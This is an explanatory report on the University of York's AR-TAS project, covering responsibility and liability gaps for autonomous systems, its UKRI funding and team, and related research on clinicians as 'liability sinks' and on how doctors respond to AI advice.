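# Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) at the University of York: origins, funding, people and aims

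## What was AR-TAS, and what earlier work at York led to it?

Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) was a research project at the University of York, in England, on how to trace and allocate responsibility for what autonomous systems decide and cause. Ibrahim Habli, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical systems, led it. York announced it in November 2021 as a 30-month project with £700,000 of public money, to be shared between engineers, philosophers and lawyers. The university's press notice of the award, *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*, presents the project's question from the point of view of someone affected by an autonomous system: how can anyone work out who answers for what it did and for the consequences?

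### Why responsibility is hard to place

The York researchers use "autonomous system" to mean a system that makes decisions independently of human control. They treat autonomy as a spectrum. Machines that both decide and act, such as self-driving cars, are near the top. Advisory systems, which do some or most of the deciding and leave a person to act on the result, are lower down.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the vision software of a car driving itself through a city calculates an 83% probability that a pedestrian is in one part of the picture. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human eye, the software gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. If the car then brakes too late and hits the pedestrian, the passenger, the engineers and the company have all contributed to the accident, but each has a fair excuse. The passenger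 was not driving. The engineers trained a model on data and wrote no rule telling the car to ignore the pedestrian, and they may be unable to explain the misreading even afterwards. The company chose to put the car on the road, but it could not have listed in advance every scene the car would meet.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a system only gives advice and a human makes the final decision. The York group's standard example is the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It takes 48 variables from the patient's electronic record, assigns the patient to one of 750 states, and recommends dose bands for intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) over a four-hour window. A doctor decides whether to follow the advice. *Artificial intelligence in health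 care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) argues that this decision gives the doctor only partial control, because the doctor cannot change how the system reaches its recommendation and often cannot find out how it did so. Doctors who work out the treatment themselves gain little from the tool, while those who accept its advice without question give up the control that was supposed to make them accountable.

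*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from AR-TAS, rejects shifting blame onto AI systems. It points out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. It also holds that such systems are not moral agents, because they cannot choose not to act as they do.

A responsibility gap is a situation in which no human meets the usual conditions, such as control and knowledge, for being morally responsible for a harm. A liability gap is one in which the usual conditions for making someone compensate the victim are not met. A responsibility gap can exist without a liability gap, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harms that were not their fault.

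A third term, "assurance case", comes from engineering and means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. The best-known kind is the safety case, in which developers set out why a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. AR-TAS planned to argue for responsibility in the same way, and its main output, according to the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)*, would be a "responsibility assurance case".

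Some philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope, with various constructive proposals in between. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) takes the deflationary view that designers answer for the design and performance of a medical AI, the doctor and hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the treating physician answers for acting on its output. That may hold even when the AI behaves in a way nobody anticipated. This allocation makes clear who answers for what, but it does less to address the York group's worry about whether a doctor who could not have known better deserves the blame.

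### Control over the "what" and the "how"

The group was working on that worry three years before the grant. In September 2018 Habli and the philosopher Zoe Porter presented a workshop paper, *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, with Helen Monkhouse of the vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and John Bragg of the missile maker MBDA. They started from the term "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias had introduced in 2004 for machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. The paper distinguished two kinds of control that can be lost. Causal control is control over what a system can do, and epistemic control is control over how it does it, which depends on understanding the system. For example, giving a car the ability to overtake involves causal control, while epistemic control depends on understanding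 how the car will use that ability.

With conventional machines, engineers have much of both. They draw a boundary around the system, identify the hazards inside it, add safety functions in proportion to the risk, and test the result. Approval of a new car or aircraft type depends on predictability. If the first one is safe and the factory works properly, the thousandth will behave the same way.

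This reasoning fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Two cars built to the same design can come to behave differently, so approving the type no longer gives assurance about each individual car. When one of them does something dangerous, engineers may not be able to tell whether the design or the learning was at fault. Limits on what the machine may learn could also block a safer action that no designer had foreseen. Cars diverge in this way only if they keep learning separately after release, but the decisions of a fleet running one fixed model could be just as opaque.

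Porter and colleagues diagnosed the problem but did not propose a method for solving it. They set the law aside and ended with open questions, including how confidently engineers should be able to distinguish a learning error from a design error, and what standard should settle a trade-off between explainability and effectiveness.

### From intention to specification

*Mind the Gaps*, published online in 2019 and in print in 2020 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, widened the argument and proposed remedies. Porter and Habli wrote it with Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch, the intensive-care doctor Tom Lawton, the software engineer John McDermid and the lawyer Phillip Morgan. They added a third gap, the semantic gap, which precedes the other two. It is the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it.

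Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to the complexity and unpredictability of both the environment and the system, and to the growing transfer of decisions from people to the system. In city driving, nobody can write down every situation on the road, and traffic changes over the years. A self-driving car needs several kinds of sensor, and algorithms that predict what other road users will do. Where no backup driver is ready to take over, the specification has to cover what the car should do in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

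A machine learning model can learn behaviour that no one can spell out. The difficulty then shifts from writing the specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches what people wanted, which Burton and colleagues call a "no free lunch" effect.

The AI Clinician has a different form of the same problem. Doctors disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors, and best practice keeps changing. The system models treatment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each choice depends only on the present state, so it ignores the patient's history. It also can't examine patients, so it might recommend more fluid for someone who a doctor can see already has too much. Testing it directly would mean following its advice and comparing the results with ordinary care, which could harm patients. Its developers instead estimated the value of its recommendations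 from records of past treatment, which required them to model the doctors' decisions as if they ignored the patient's history too.

Developers in both fields currently narrow the semantic gap mostly by limiting what the machine does. They confine cars to mapped districts or certain stretches of motorway, have them stop at the roadside when the system is uncertain, or keep a human in charge. These measures work, but they lose some of the benefit the system was built to provide.

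To address the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues proposed reflective equilibrium, a method drawn mainly from the political philosopher John Rawls. It involves going back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. In the York version, a design team does this with people who understand both the technology and its setting and have nothing to gain from the answer. They use simulation to produce borderline scenarios, such as whether a car may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle. The team judges each scenario, checks the judgement against its moral principles and what is technically feasible, and revises. It may then write a fuller specification or restrict what the system does. Burton and colleagues expect far-fetched dilemmas to drop out early, including the "trolley problem", in which a driver must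 choose between killing one person and killing five.

Burton and colleagues rightly call this a partial solution. It gives manufacturers a clearer understanding of what they intend the system to do, which bears on both control and knowledge, but it does not address responsibility for events after the design phase. It would need firm time limits to keep up with changing technology, and ideally oversight by regulators, which would be a significant change for most of them. Their own "no free lunch" point also implies that a better specification does not guarantee that a trained model will meet it. They only sketched how the method might work in the two cases and did not try it with a design team.

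### Who pays when a machine replaces an employee

The account of the liability gap rests on English tort law, the body of civil law under which injured people claim compensation. Suppose a doctor's careless treatment kills a patient. The doctor has committed the tort of negligence, and the hospital must pay too, even if it did nothing wrong, because employers are vicariously liable for torts closely connected with their employees' work. If a machine doing the doctor's job makes the same mistake, the hospital is not vicariously liable, because the machine is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort. The family could still sue the hospital for its own carelessness in choosing or maintaining the machine, but a hospital that followed the manufacturer's guidance was probably not careless.

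Claims against the manufacturer do not solve this problem. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant must prove a defect, but not fault, and the Act probably does not cover software supplied without a physical medium. Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect arose after they supplied the product, as it may when a system keeps learning. An ordinary negligence claim requires proof of fault, which is hard to establish when the system behaved in ways its makers did not expect.

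This creates a perverse incentive, because an organisation can reduce its exposure to claims by replacing staff with machines, even when the machines are more dangerous. Burton and colleagues argue for "tech neutrality", the principle that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology whose risks to others equal those of the old one. They propose a statute that would treat an autonomous system as if it were a person solely to make its user liable for the harm it does. They reject full legal personhood, which would let a machine own property and bring lawsuits. They also reject relying only on stronger claims against manufacturers, since users would still escape liability by switching to machines.

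How much the proposal would change depends on the case. For self-driving cars, Parliament had already made the vehicle's insurer liable through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. That solution depends on compulsory motor insurance and does not extend to other autonomous systems. With the AI Clinician, the doctor can still be sued, so the gap arises only where the doctor reasonably relied on bad advice. The proposal would do more elsewhere, but it needs legislation, and it secures compensation without settling who deserves blame.

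Several of the same researchers later stressed a different danger in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). They argue that doctors may be held liable for errors made largely by the software, because they are the easiest people to sue. They also ask whether a machine should be judged against a reasonable AI system or a reasonable clinician, which would have to be settled under any form of vicarious liability for machines.

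Near the end of *Mind the Gaps*, Burton and colleagues suggested that a safety case should show how moral and legal responsibility is divided between the manufacturer, the operator and the user. They described this and their other longer-term proposals as "largely aspirational". AR-TAS later set out to turn that component of a safety case into a separate assurance case.

### The people and the programme behind the work

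The collaboration began before the grant. *Mind the Gaps* was written by Burton and the five people most often linked with AR-TAS (Habli, Lawton, McDermid, Morgan and Porter). The University of York's *Project team* page lists all five except Lawton as investigators. Lawton's hospital trust in Bradford was a project partner, as was Monkhouse's employer, HORIBA MIRA.

Much of this continuity came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which partly supported *Mind the Gaps*. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, had concluded in a 2016 review that assurance and regulation were among the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. The University of York (2017) announced the programme in November 2017, with £10 million from the foundation, £2 million from the university, and McDermid in charge. It began in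 January 2018 with five years of initial funding. Five of the eight people on the AR-TAS team page held posts in the programme. Lawton and Burton joined as visiting fellows.

The AAIP was far larger than AR-TAS and mostly concerned with safety. By its close in 2023 it had funded 26 demonstrator projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024 as another partnership between the university and the foundation, worth £10 million. These figures are hard to match to the funder's own, because Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* page gives a single grant value of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, covering both the programme and the Centre. If that total includes the £10 million pledged in 2017, the foundation's share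 of the Centre would be about £3.9 million.

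## How was AR-TAS funded, and where did it sit in the UKRI programme?

AR-TAS was one of four projects on responsibility within Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), a British research programme of about £33 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, paid for the programme, and one of its councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran it. By the time York applied, UKRI had committed most of the money to a coordinating centre and six larger projects.

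### The programme, its Hub and its nodes

The programme grew out of EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative, and King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) describes it as "community-led". UKRI paid for it from the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million fund for research that crossed disciplines or met the needs of government departments. According to Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), the fund supported 34 programmes and 1,006 projects. The fund suited complex programmes of £10 million or more. No single research council owned the money, and the councils told the evaluators that this had made them less possessive about it.

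Technopolis also found that papers from the fund's projects had authors from a wider mix of disciplines than UKRI papers in general, with scores of 1.35 and 1.10 against a world average of 1. Only 56% of the projects had published anything by then, and the 1.35 score covers the whole fund, so it is weak evidence about any one programme.

UKRI set up the coordinating centre, the TAS Hub, in 2020. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence, led it from Southampton, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners. More than 60 other organisations joined, including the BBC, IBM and BAE Systems. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* gives the Hub's budget as £12 million. King's College London puts it at £11.7 million, including £4 million for "pump-priming" projects (small grants to get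 new research started). King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* lists the project as running from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024.

The six larger projects, which UKRI called nodes, each studied one property that a trustworthy system needs. Controls, Drives & Automation's *New Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects launched* (2020) reported their launch on 5 November 2020. UKRI named these subjects and leaders:

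| Node | Lead university | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

Each node received about £3 million, according to King's College London. National Technology News' *Universities get £3m to bring trust to autonomous systems* gives the same sum for the Trust node.

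UKRI funded six nodes, the number the University of Southampton gives in its description of the Hub. Some descriptions of the programme give seven. Horizon's early notice, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, mentions seven that UKRI had yet to award, and King's still counted seven in April 2022.

The missing node was probably responsibility. Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node* lists "responsibility" among the other nodes it would work with. The sums also fit, because a Hub at £11.7 million and seven nodes at £3 million each come to £32.7 million, the same total as the Hub, six nodes and the £3 million that UKRI offered for responsibility projects in 2021. If so, UKRI divided one node's money among several smaller projects, which would explain why AR-TAS, at £700,000, had less than a quarter of a node's budget.

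### The 2021 call on responsibility

UKRI opened the competition on 10 February 2021 (UKRI, 2021). It offered up to £3 million for at most four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each. EPSRC led the call with the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council. UKRI wanted teams that combined disciplines, particularly ones that included the social sciences, arts and humanities.

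The call's question had two parts: how people can design and develop autonomous systems that are ethical and can operate legally, and how they can do so such that responsibility for the systems' decisions, failures and overall impact can be traced. York proposed a method of tracing and allocating responsibility, which addressed the second part almost directly.

UKRI suggested several topics without limiting applicants to them:

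- ways to make systems accountable, for example through transparency and auditing
- privacy, fairness and the handling of data
- what autonomy means for different kinds of responsibility, including role, moral, causal, civil and criminal responsibility
- public attitudes to responsibility, and how responsibility relates to trust

York's bid fell mainly under the third topic. When the University of York announced the award, Porter listed causal, role, moral and legal responsibility, and said that a complete answer had to consider all of them and how they relate.

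UKRI also ruled out general work on "responsible research and innovation", an approach in which researchers consider the social effects of their work during the research and involve the people it may affect. Applicants had to propose design methods, models or techniques that help identify who is responsible, and to explain how these were tailored to autonomous systems. This requirement suited a group that already worked with assurance cases.

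The assessment had two stages. EPSRC first sent each proposal to expert reviewers and rejected proposals that lacked enough support. The remaining applicants could reply to the reviewers' comments before a panel interviewed them. The lead researcher could bring up to two colleagues, and EPSRC expected at least one person at the interview to come from a collaborating institution. The panel then ranked the proposals. Research quality and fit to the call counted most, followed by national importance and the strength of the team and its partners. Management, resources and plans for engagement counted for less.

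The competition closed on 13 May 2021, and EPSRC scheduled interviews for the week of 6 September. The University of Edinburgh announced its award on 18 November. York announced its own on 24 November, less than six weeks before the compulsory start date of 1 January 2022.

### The conditions of the grant

UKRI set stricter terms than usual, which it attributed to the nature of the funding. Every project had to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months. Universities could charge earlier spending to the grant only if they incurred it after receiving their offer letters. UKRI would allow extensions only in exceptional circumstances under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law. Universities had to cover any overspending themselves.

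The grant holder also had to tell UKRI immediately if spending differed from the annual plan by more than 5%, and to report progress twice a year. EPSRC could review a project at any time and cut or end its funding if the review was unsatisfactory.

Each project also had to stay aligned with the programme's aims and work "in strategic partnership with the Nodes and the Hub". The organisations within a project had to sign an agreement on resources, intellectual property and the right to exploit results. UKRI required each successful project to refer to the TAS programme in its title, which is probably why the York, Oxford and Edinburgh projects all have "Trustworthy Autonomous Systems" in their names.

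AR-TAS was due to end on 30 June 2024, thirty months from 1 January 2022, but its actual end date is unconfirmed. The project's home page at the University of York gives the grant reference, EP/W011239/1, but no end date. AR-TAS may not have finished on time despite the rule against extensions, because at least one of the other projects ran late. The University of Edinburgh's *Making Systems Answer* records that Edinburgh's project ended on 31 October 2024, four months after the planned finish.

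### What the £700,000 may mean

The University of York said that its academics "have been awarded £700,000". UKRI's call offered grants "at 80% full economic cost". A project's full economic cost includes direct costs, such as the salaries of researchers hired for it, and a share of the university's overheads, such as buildings and administration. UKRI pays 80% of that cost and the university pays the rest, so the £700,000 could be either the full cost or UKRI's share.

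Edinburgh's figures suggest how the rule worked in this call. University of Edinburgh lists three sums from UKRI for its project:

£145,971 + £257,661 + £295,970 = £699,602

80% of £699,602 = £559,682

The second result matches the grant of "over £559,000" in the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. The arithmetic suggests that UKRI paid about £560,000 and that the three sums add up to the full cost, even though the university lists them as UKRI funding. Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives £690,000 for the same project, so even one university's figures are inconsistent.

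The £700,000 York announced is somewhat more likely to be the project's full cost than UKRI's contribution, but the announcement alone is not enough to be sure. If it was the full cost, UKRI paid about £560,000 and York about £140,000. If it was UKRI's contribution, the full cost was £875,000 and York's share was £175,000. York's wording suggests that it was UKRI's contribution. However, the Edinburgh total is only £398 below the call's £700,000 limit, which looks like a budget drawn up to fit a limit on the full cost, and the same limit would have applied to York.

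### The other three responsibility projects

In May 2023, Riley interviewed the leaders of AR-TAS and two of the other projects for *AI & Taking Responsibility*, an episode of the Hub's podcast. All three teams combined disciplines but worked on different parts of the problem.

Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute led Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS), with researchers from Leeds, York and University College London. The institute describes the project's subject as change after a system enters service, either in its surroundings or in the system itself as it goes on learning. Porter, Habli and their co-authors had raised the problem of continued learning in their 2018 paper. Kunze told Riley that the team was generating unusual driving situations to test software in a simulator, and studying what a driving test for autonomous vehicles might involve.

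Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, led Making Systems Answer. Her team saw responsibility gaps as an old problem, since people often act without full knowledge or control. In the team's view, people become more responsible over time by answering to one another for what they did. The team held focus groups in health, government and finance to find out what answers people expect. It also hoped to design software to help people affected by a system get answers from those behind it. Vallor stressed to Riley that software alone cannot be answerable, and that the "system" in the project's name includes people and organisations. The approach complements York's because, even if an assurance case establishes who is responsible for a harm, the injured person may still need an explanation from them.

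The fourth project was probably Computational Agent Responsibility, a collaboration between Manchester and Leeds. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* describes the project's aim as a framework that is philosophically justifiable and that engineers can implement and verify. The researchers wanted to use responsibilities to guide a software agent's own decisions, whereas AR-TAS set out to trace responsibility among the people around a system.

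The evidence for counting it as the fourth is good but incomplete. EPSRC funded it, and the University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility* gives an end date of 30 June 2024, the date projects from the call were due to finish. But Leeds records a start date of 31 January 2022, about a month after the compulsory one, and the title lacks the required reference to the programme. Leeds also gives a value of £284,918, below the call's minimum, although that may be only the Leeds share of a joint grant.

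Sources differ on how many projects the responsibility call funded. The Responsible Technology Institute's early Oxford notice, *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*, calls RAILS "one of three projects", but a later account of a meeting between the teams lists four. UKRI may have confirmed the fourth award after the others, which would also explain the later start date at Leeds, but that is a guess.

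### York's place in the programme and the Edinburgh declaration

York had two other links to the programme besides AR-TAS. Calinescu led the Resilience node at York, and Habli was also an investigator on it. Richard Hawkins of York worked on the assurance part of RAILS. He studied what happens to an assurance case when the software or its surroundings change, since an argument that was sound at release may no longer hold. An assurance case for responsibility would have the same problem if, for example, a different company took over maintenance of the system.

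The AR-TAS team also took part in the programme's closing showcase in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. *TAS Showcase 2024* (UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, 2024) lists Porter as a speaker in a session on responsibility in AI healthcare systems, with researchers from Edinburgh and Southampton. Habli was on the transport panel, and the self-driving car company Wayve, a partner in AR-TAS, had its own slot in the transport session. Two exhibition stands were titled "Responsibility for Autonomous Systems". One offered to help organisations understand their responsibilities, and the other covered the difficulty of holding people responsible when things go wrong.

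The four responsibility teams had already met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023 to share preliminary findings and look for common ground. Responsible AI UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* introduces the resulting joint statement as a summary of what they agreed on across computer science, robotics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. The teams hoped it would start a wider conversation about what matters most when people talk about "Responsible AI", and they planned a longer version with concrete examples.

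The declaration covers responsibility in the design, development, procurement, use, governance and regulation of AI. It is broader than the 2021 call, which concentrated on design and development, because it includes the organisations that buy these systems and the authorities that regulate them. The declaration presents the researchers' own views, which are not necessarily those of the wider programme, its partners or their universities.

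The declaration also prompted a public discussion in Edinburgh on 27 March 2024, which Vallor chaired. The discussion was about what it would take for the idea of Responsible AI to be meaningful and lead to real change (Edinburgh Futures Institute, *Technomoral Conversations*, 2024). The speakers included Jack Stilgoe, who had worked on RAILS.

### Responsible AI UK

UKRI announced a successor of similar size before the responsibility projects had finished. The University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) introduced the new programme, Responsible AI UK, on 14 June 2023, again led by Ramchurn. Responsible AI UK was the largest item in the package of AI investments described in UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*.

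The new programme had a wider remit than autonomous systems. Its plans included large research projects, collaborations with businesses, training, and advice to government on policy and regulation. EPSRC and UKRI's Technology Missions Fund funded it. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes it as a four-year programme and reports a further £4 million on top of the original £31 million. This explains the £35 million total in *Vision to Reality* (2024), Responsible AI UK's annual report for 2023–24. By the time of that report, Responsible AI UK had put more than £17 million into projects.

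## Who worked on AR-TAS, and what did each discipline bring?

The AR-TAS team came from computer science, philosophy and law. The University of York's team page lists seven investigators and a research associate. The university's November 2021 announcement names six investigators, omitting Philippa Ryan, whom the team page lists alongside Zoe Porter as a "researcher co-investigator". Ryan may have joined after the award.

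### The investigators

Three of the seven came from software and safety engineering. Ibrahim Habli, who led the project, already had experience of medical software through a 2015 Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship, which let him work with the NHS on evidence-based ways to assure complex digital tools. John McDermid had been professor of software engineering at York since 1987. He had also seen the law applied to engineering failures, as an expert witness in several cases about complex systems. Ryan, whose background most closely matched the planned responsibility assurance case, had more than 20 years' experience of safety-critical software, some of it in industry, where she wrote assurance cases.

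Paul Noordhof, a philosopher, brought expertise in the theory of causation. His book *A Variety of Causes* (2020) defends a counterfactual theory, which explains causes in terms of what would have happened without them. Tracing responsibility for an accident involves asking what would have happened otherwise, but the answer rarely identifies just one person. If an AI system recommends a harmful drug dose, the harm might not have happened if the developer had chosen different data, the hospital had not bought the system, or the doctor had rejected the recommendation.

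Porter worked on moral responsibility, the question of which of those people deserve blame. She had a doctorate in philosophy but worked in the computer science department, and had once been chief speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher, worked on the ethics and politics of machine learning.

Phillip Morgan, the only lawyer, specialises in tort law, particularly vicarious liability. Courts in England, Ireland and Australia have cited his work. Joanna Al-Qaddoumi, the research associate, belonged to the computer science department and the AAIP.

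### Medicine, the partners and the panel

None of the investigators was a doctor. Much of the medical knowledge in the group's publications came from Tom Lawton, a long-standing co-author who was head of clinical AI at Bradford Teaching Hospitals, one of the project's seven partners. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) aims to help clinicians ask the right questions about clinical AI.

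Two other partners, NHS Digital and Ufonia, worked in healthcare. NHS Digital ran national IT systems for the health service in England at the time, and Ufonia makes an automated assistant that telephones patients. HORIBA MIRA and Wayve brought experience of vehicles. Lloyd's Register Foundation and Sheffield Robotics were the remaining partners. York wanted the partners to take a leading role in defining and carrying out real-world case studies, which would help it evaluate the project's method.

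A separate panel of ten experts advised the project. Four were legal scholars, two were philosophers, and the others were a NASA computer scientist, a vehicle security specialist from Jaguar Land Rover, the technology director of Lloyd's Register Foundation and a patient-safety lead from NHS Digital. Four of the ten worked for York or partner organisations, so the panel was better placed to advise than to provide independent scrutiny.

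### Why the lawyer was "in the room"

In the May 2023 podcast, Habli told Riley that the disciplines had to work side by side. On AR-TAS, he said, "the lawyer is in the room", and lawyers and philosophers helped to lead the discussions. He contrasted this with projects in which researchers explore the ethical and technical questions themselves and leave regulation to the lawyers.

Well over a year into the project, the team was still trying to agree on what responsibility, agency, intelligence and autonomy meant. Habli thought the work required humility from everyone, since a doctor can question an engineer's knowledge of diabetes just as the engineer can question the doctor's knowledge of the technology.

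He thought that engineers, his own profession, had the most to learn and were about twenty years behind clinicians in dealing with ethically sensitive decisions. He said clinicians make such decisions every day, while engineers who are asked about them tend to wonder what they have done wrong. He partly blamed educators, including himself. He also argued that engineers could not wait for regulators to tell them what to do, because companies were already deploying autonomous systems and new rules take a long time to write.

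### The doctor as a liability sink

The paper on "liability sinks" that Lawton and colleagues published in February 2024 is an example of the collaboration. Lawton, Porter and Habli conceived it and wrote the first draft with Morgan and others. In his declaration of interests, Lawton described himself as "a potential liability sink". The team credited the AR-TAS grant and the MPS Foundation, which funds research for the Medical Protection Society, an organisation that supports doctors facing negligence claims.

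A liability sink is a person who absorbs legal liability that others would otherwise share. The name comes from the heat sink, a part that draws heat away from a computer chip. Lawton and colleagues illustrate the risk with a system that reads a diabetic patient's electronic record and recommends starting insulin. The doctor talks to the patient, then accepts or overrides the recommendation. NHS England's guidance requires a health professional to make the final decision. Companies also have reason to prefer this arrangement, because software that supports a clinician gets to market faster and more cheaply than software that makes the diagnosis.

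The doctor has less control than this suggests. The system might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and a doctor who knows nothing about the training data would be unaware of it. The recommendation may still make the doctor doubt their own judgement. Deciding first and then checking the decision against the software helps only if the two agree.

If the patient comes to harm, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. A product liability claim against the software company faces the obstacles described in *Mind the Gaps*, while a negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The hospital may have to pay through vicarious liability, but only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor could then ask the company for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but would have to prove that the company was also liable, and the company's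 contract may rule out such claims.

Lawton and colleagues also write that doctors involved in medical errors can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and that learning from the mistake is one way they cope. If nobody can explain why the software went wrong, the main lesson may be to stop using it.

Lawton and colleagues discuss insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and software companies, a remedy Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham had proposed in 2020, but they give more attention to changing what the software does. In the diabetes example, it could predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. A more advanced system could talk directly with the patient about their worries about insulin. Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the UK may need to reform product liability, as the European Union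 was planning to do.

They accept that redesigning the software may not remove the doctor's liability, but they claim that doctors would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understood and controlled. This is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence for it.

### How exposed are doctors?

Other lawyers, Fotheringham and Smith (2024), also concluded in *Accidental injustice* that clinicians in England and Wales would probably be solely liable in negligence for harm caused by defective software.

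In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that doctors who override an AI system are not automatically negligent, even if the system is more accurate than the average doctor. Under the *Bolam* test in English law, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion is logical. A duty to rely on AI would arise only if the institution had endorsed the tool and the doctor had enough information to judge its output. Courts could also draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information about the system.

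Doctors in the NHS also have financial protection. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, confirms that its indemnity schemes cover such claims when they involve AI, subject to the schemes' usual terms. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies to clinical negligence and that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which they keep even when they pass the work to someone else. That duty may make the trust itself easier to sue. For an NHS doctor, a finding of fault, the stress of a claim and possible professional discipline are therefore greater risks than financial loss.

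The courts have had little opportunity to test any of this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims where AI was a possible factor.

### Shared CAIRE

The York and Bradford researchers next studied how doctors respond to different kinds of AI advice, in a project called Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation). The MPS Foundation funded it and AR-TAS supported it, according to the University of York's *Doctor Says No*. Lawton was a principal investigator this time, alongside Porter and Habli, and Morgan led on law.

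Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a white paper written with ten others, describe the six arrangements they compared:

| Model | What the AI provided |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; an ordinary consultation |
| 2 | A recommendation only |
| 3 | Relevant information, such as risk figures, without a recommendation |
| 4 | Information and a recommendation |
| 5 | A conversation with the patient and an agreed decision, for the doctor to approve or reject |
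| 6 | A conversation with the patient, which the doctor received with a recommendation before the consultation |

The researchers chose two decisions: whether to start a diabetic patient on insulin, and whether to advise a caesarean section. They wrote three cases for each. The AI's advice matched clinical guidance in one case and contradicted it in another. In the third, the right course was unclear and the AI oversimplified the problem.

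Twenty-one doctors each worked through three cases, making 63 simulations, with actors playing most of the patients. The team had written every AI output in advance and displayed it in an imitation patient-record system, and the doctors learned only afterwards that no real AI was involved.

Doctors generally preferred Model 3. They liked having figures to show patients, although several wanted to know where the figures came from. Recommendations caused the most difficulty when doctors disagreed with them. One doctor said that advice in favour of a vaginal birth "made me second guess myself quite a lot". Another felt slight pressure to start insulin when they would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes.

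Lawton and colleagues call this danger "algorithmic deference", which means following software against one's better judgement, particularly to avoid blame. It differs from automation bias, in which people trust a machine too much.

Every doctor said that the clinician would be liable if a patient came to harm. Under Model 5 they could have approved the AI's decision without seeing the patient, but all of them chose to see the patient. In an Alan Turing Institute survey, by contrast, only 30% of doctors clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made with AI.

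The team then asked outside doctors to review transcripts, as a rough guide to what a responsible body of medical opinion might accept. Of these reviewers, 73% agreed with the outcome of the consultation. They were less certain than the participants about who was responsible, and held the clinician responsible in only 30 of 67 answers.

The study was small, averaging about ten simulations per model, and all the doctors worked in the NHS. Each doctor tried only three of the six models, so the preference for Model 3 comes from incomplete comparisons. Leaving out the recommendation may not remove the pressure, because the white paper links one doctor's account of an "unpleasant" disagreement to Model 3.

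### From the white paper to a call for law reform

The "off-switch" in the white paper's title refers to the risk that doctors will refuse to use AI tools they find burdensome or unsafe. Its seven recommendations are:

- AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations.
- Product liability law should change before hospitals deploy tools that make recommendations.
- AI companies should give clinicians the training and information they need to take responsibility for using a tool.
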